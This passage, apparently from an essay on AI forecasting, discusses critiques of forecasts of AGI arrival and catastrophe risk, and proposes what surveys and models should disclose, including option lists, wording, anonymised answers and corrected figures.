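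Much of this applies less to arrival dates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because such events are neither unique nor very rare and forecasters can build up a record, but they worry about how the milestones are defined. When they wrote, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by results in graduate exams. The arrival of a more demanding kind of AGI is not a tail risk, but forecasters still have no record of predicting anything similar.

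Another reader of the essay pointed out a problem for forecasts of both dates and risks. A forecast used to choose a policy should cover the outcomes with and without that policy. Climate scientists can describe a world without mitigation, but AI companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a good product, so a future without any safety work is hard to imagine. The reader concluded that probabilities of catastrophe are useless for policy. That seems too strong, because forecasters can give separate answers for two stated policies, as the experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey did for a future with further protections and one without.

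### What a published forecast should disclose

Narayanan and Kapoor don't ask forecasters to stop publishing. They ask for a clear account of the process and the evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for providing one. They think governments should ignore surveys that merely report the average opinion of researchers. The experiments on wording and option lists suggest more specific requirements:

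| What to publish | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every option respondents saw, and the results from any other list | How close the answers are to an equal split, and how strong the pull is |
| The exact wording, with definitions and assumptions | Whether "AGI" means passing exams or doing jobs, and whether people forecast an event or a vote |
| The order and layout of the questions | Whether earlier answers could have influenced later ones |
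| Each person's answers, without names | How many people said 50, and whether one round number determines the median |
| A model's results under other weights and inputs | Which judgements change the date, and by how much |
| Any change made after the model ran, with the reason | How much of the forecast comes from the model |

AI Impacts already meets several of these requirements by publishing its questions and the anonymised answers from 2023. Modellers can meet the fifth with little extra work by publishing the result from each curve separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

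Surveys should report corrected figures alongside the raw ones. In the two-list example, a survey would report 43 per cent from the list with two options, 34 per cent from the list with five, and a corrected figure of 40 per cent with a margin of about four points. A reader who doubts that the pull is the same in both lists can ignore the corrected figure and still learn that the choice of list changed the answer by nine points.
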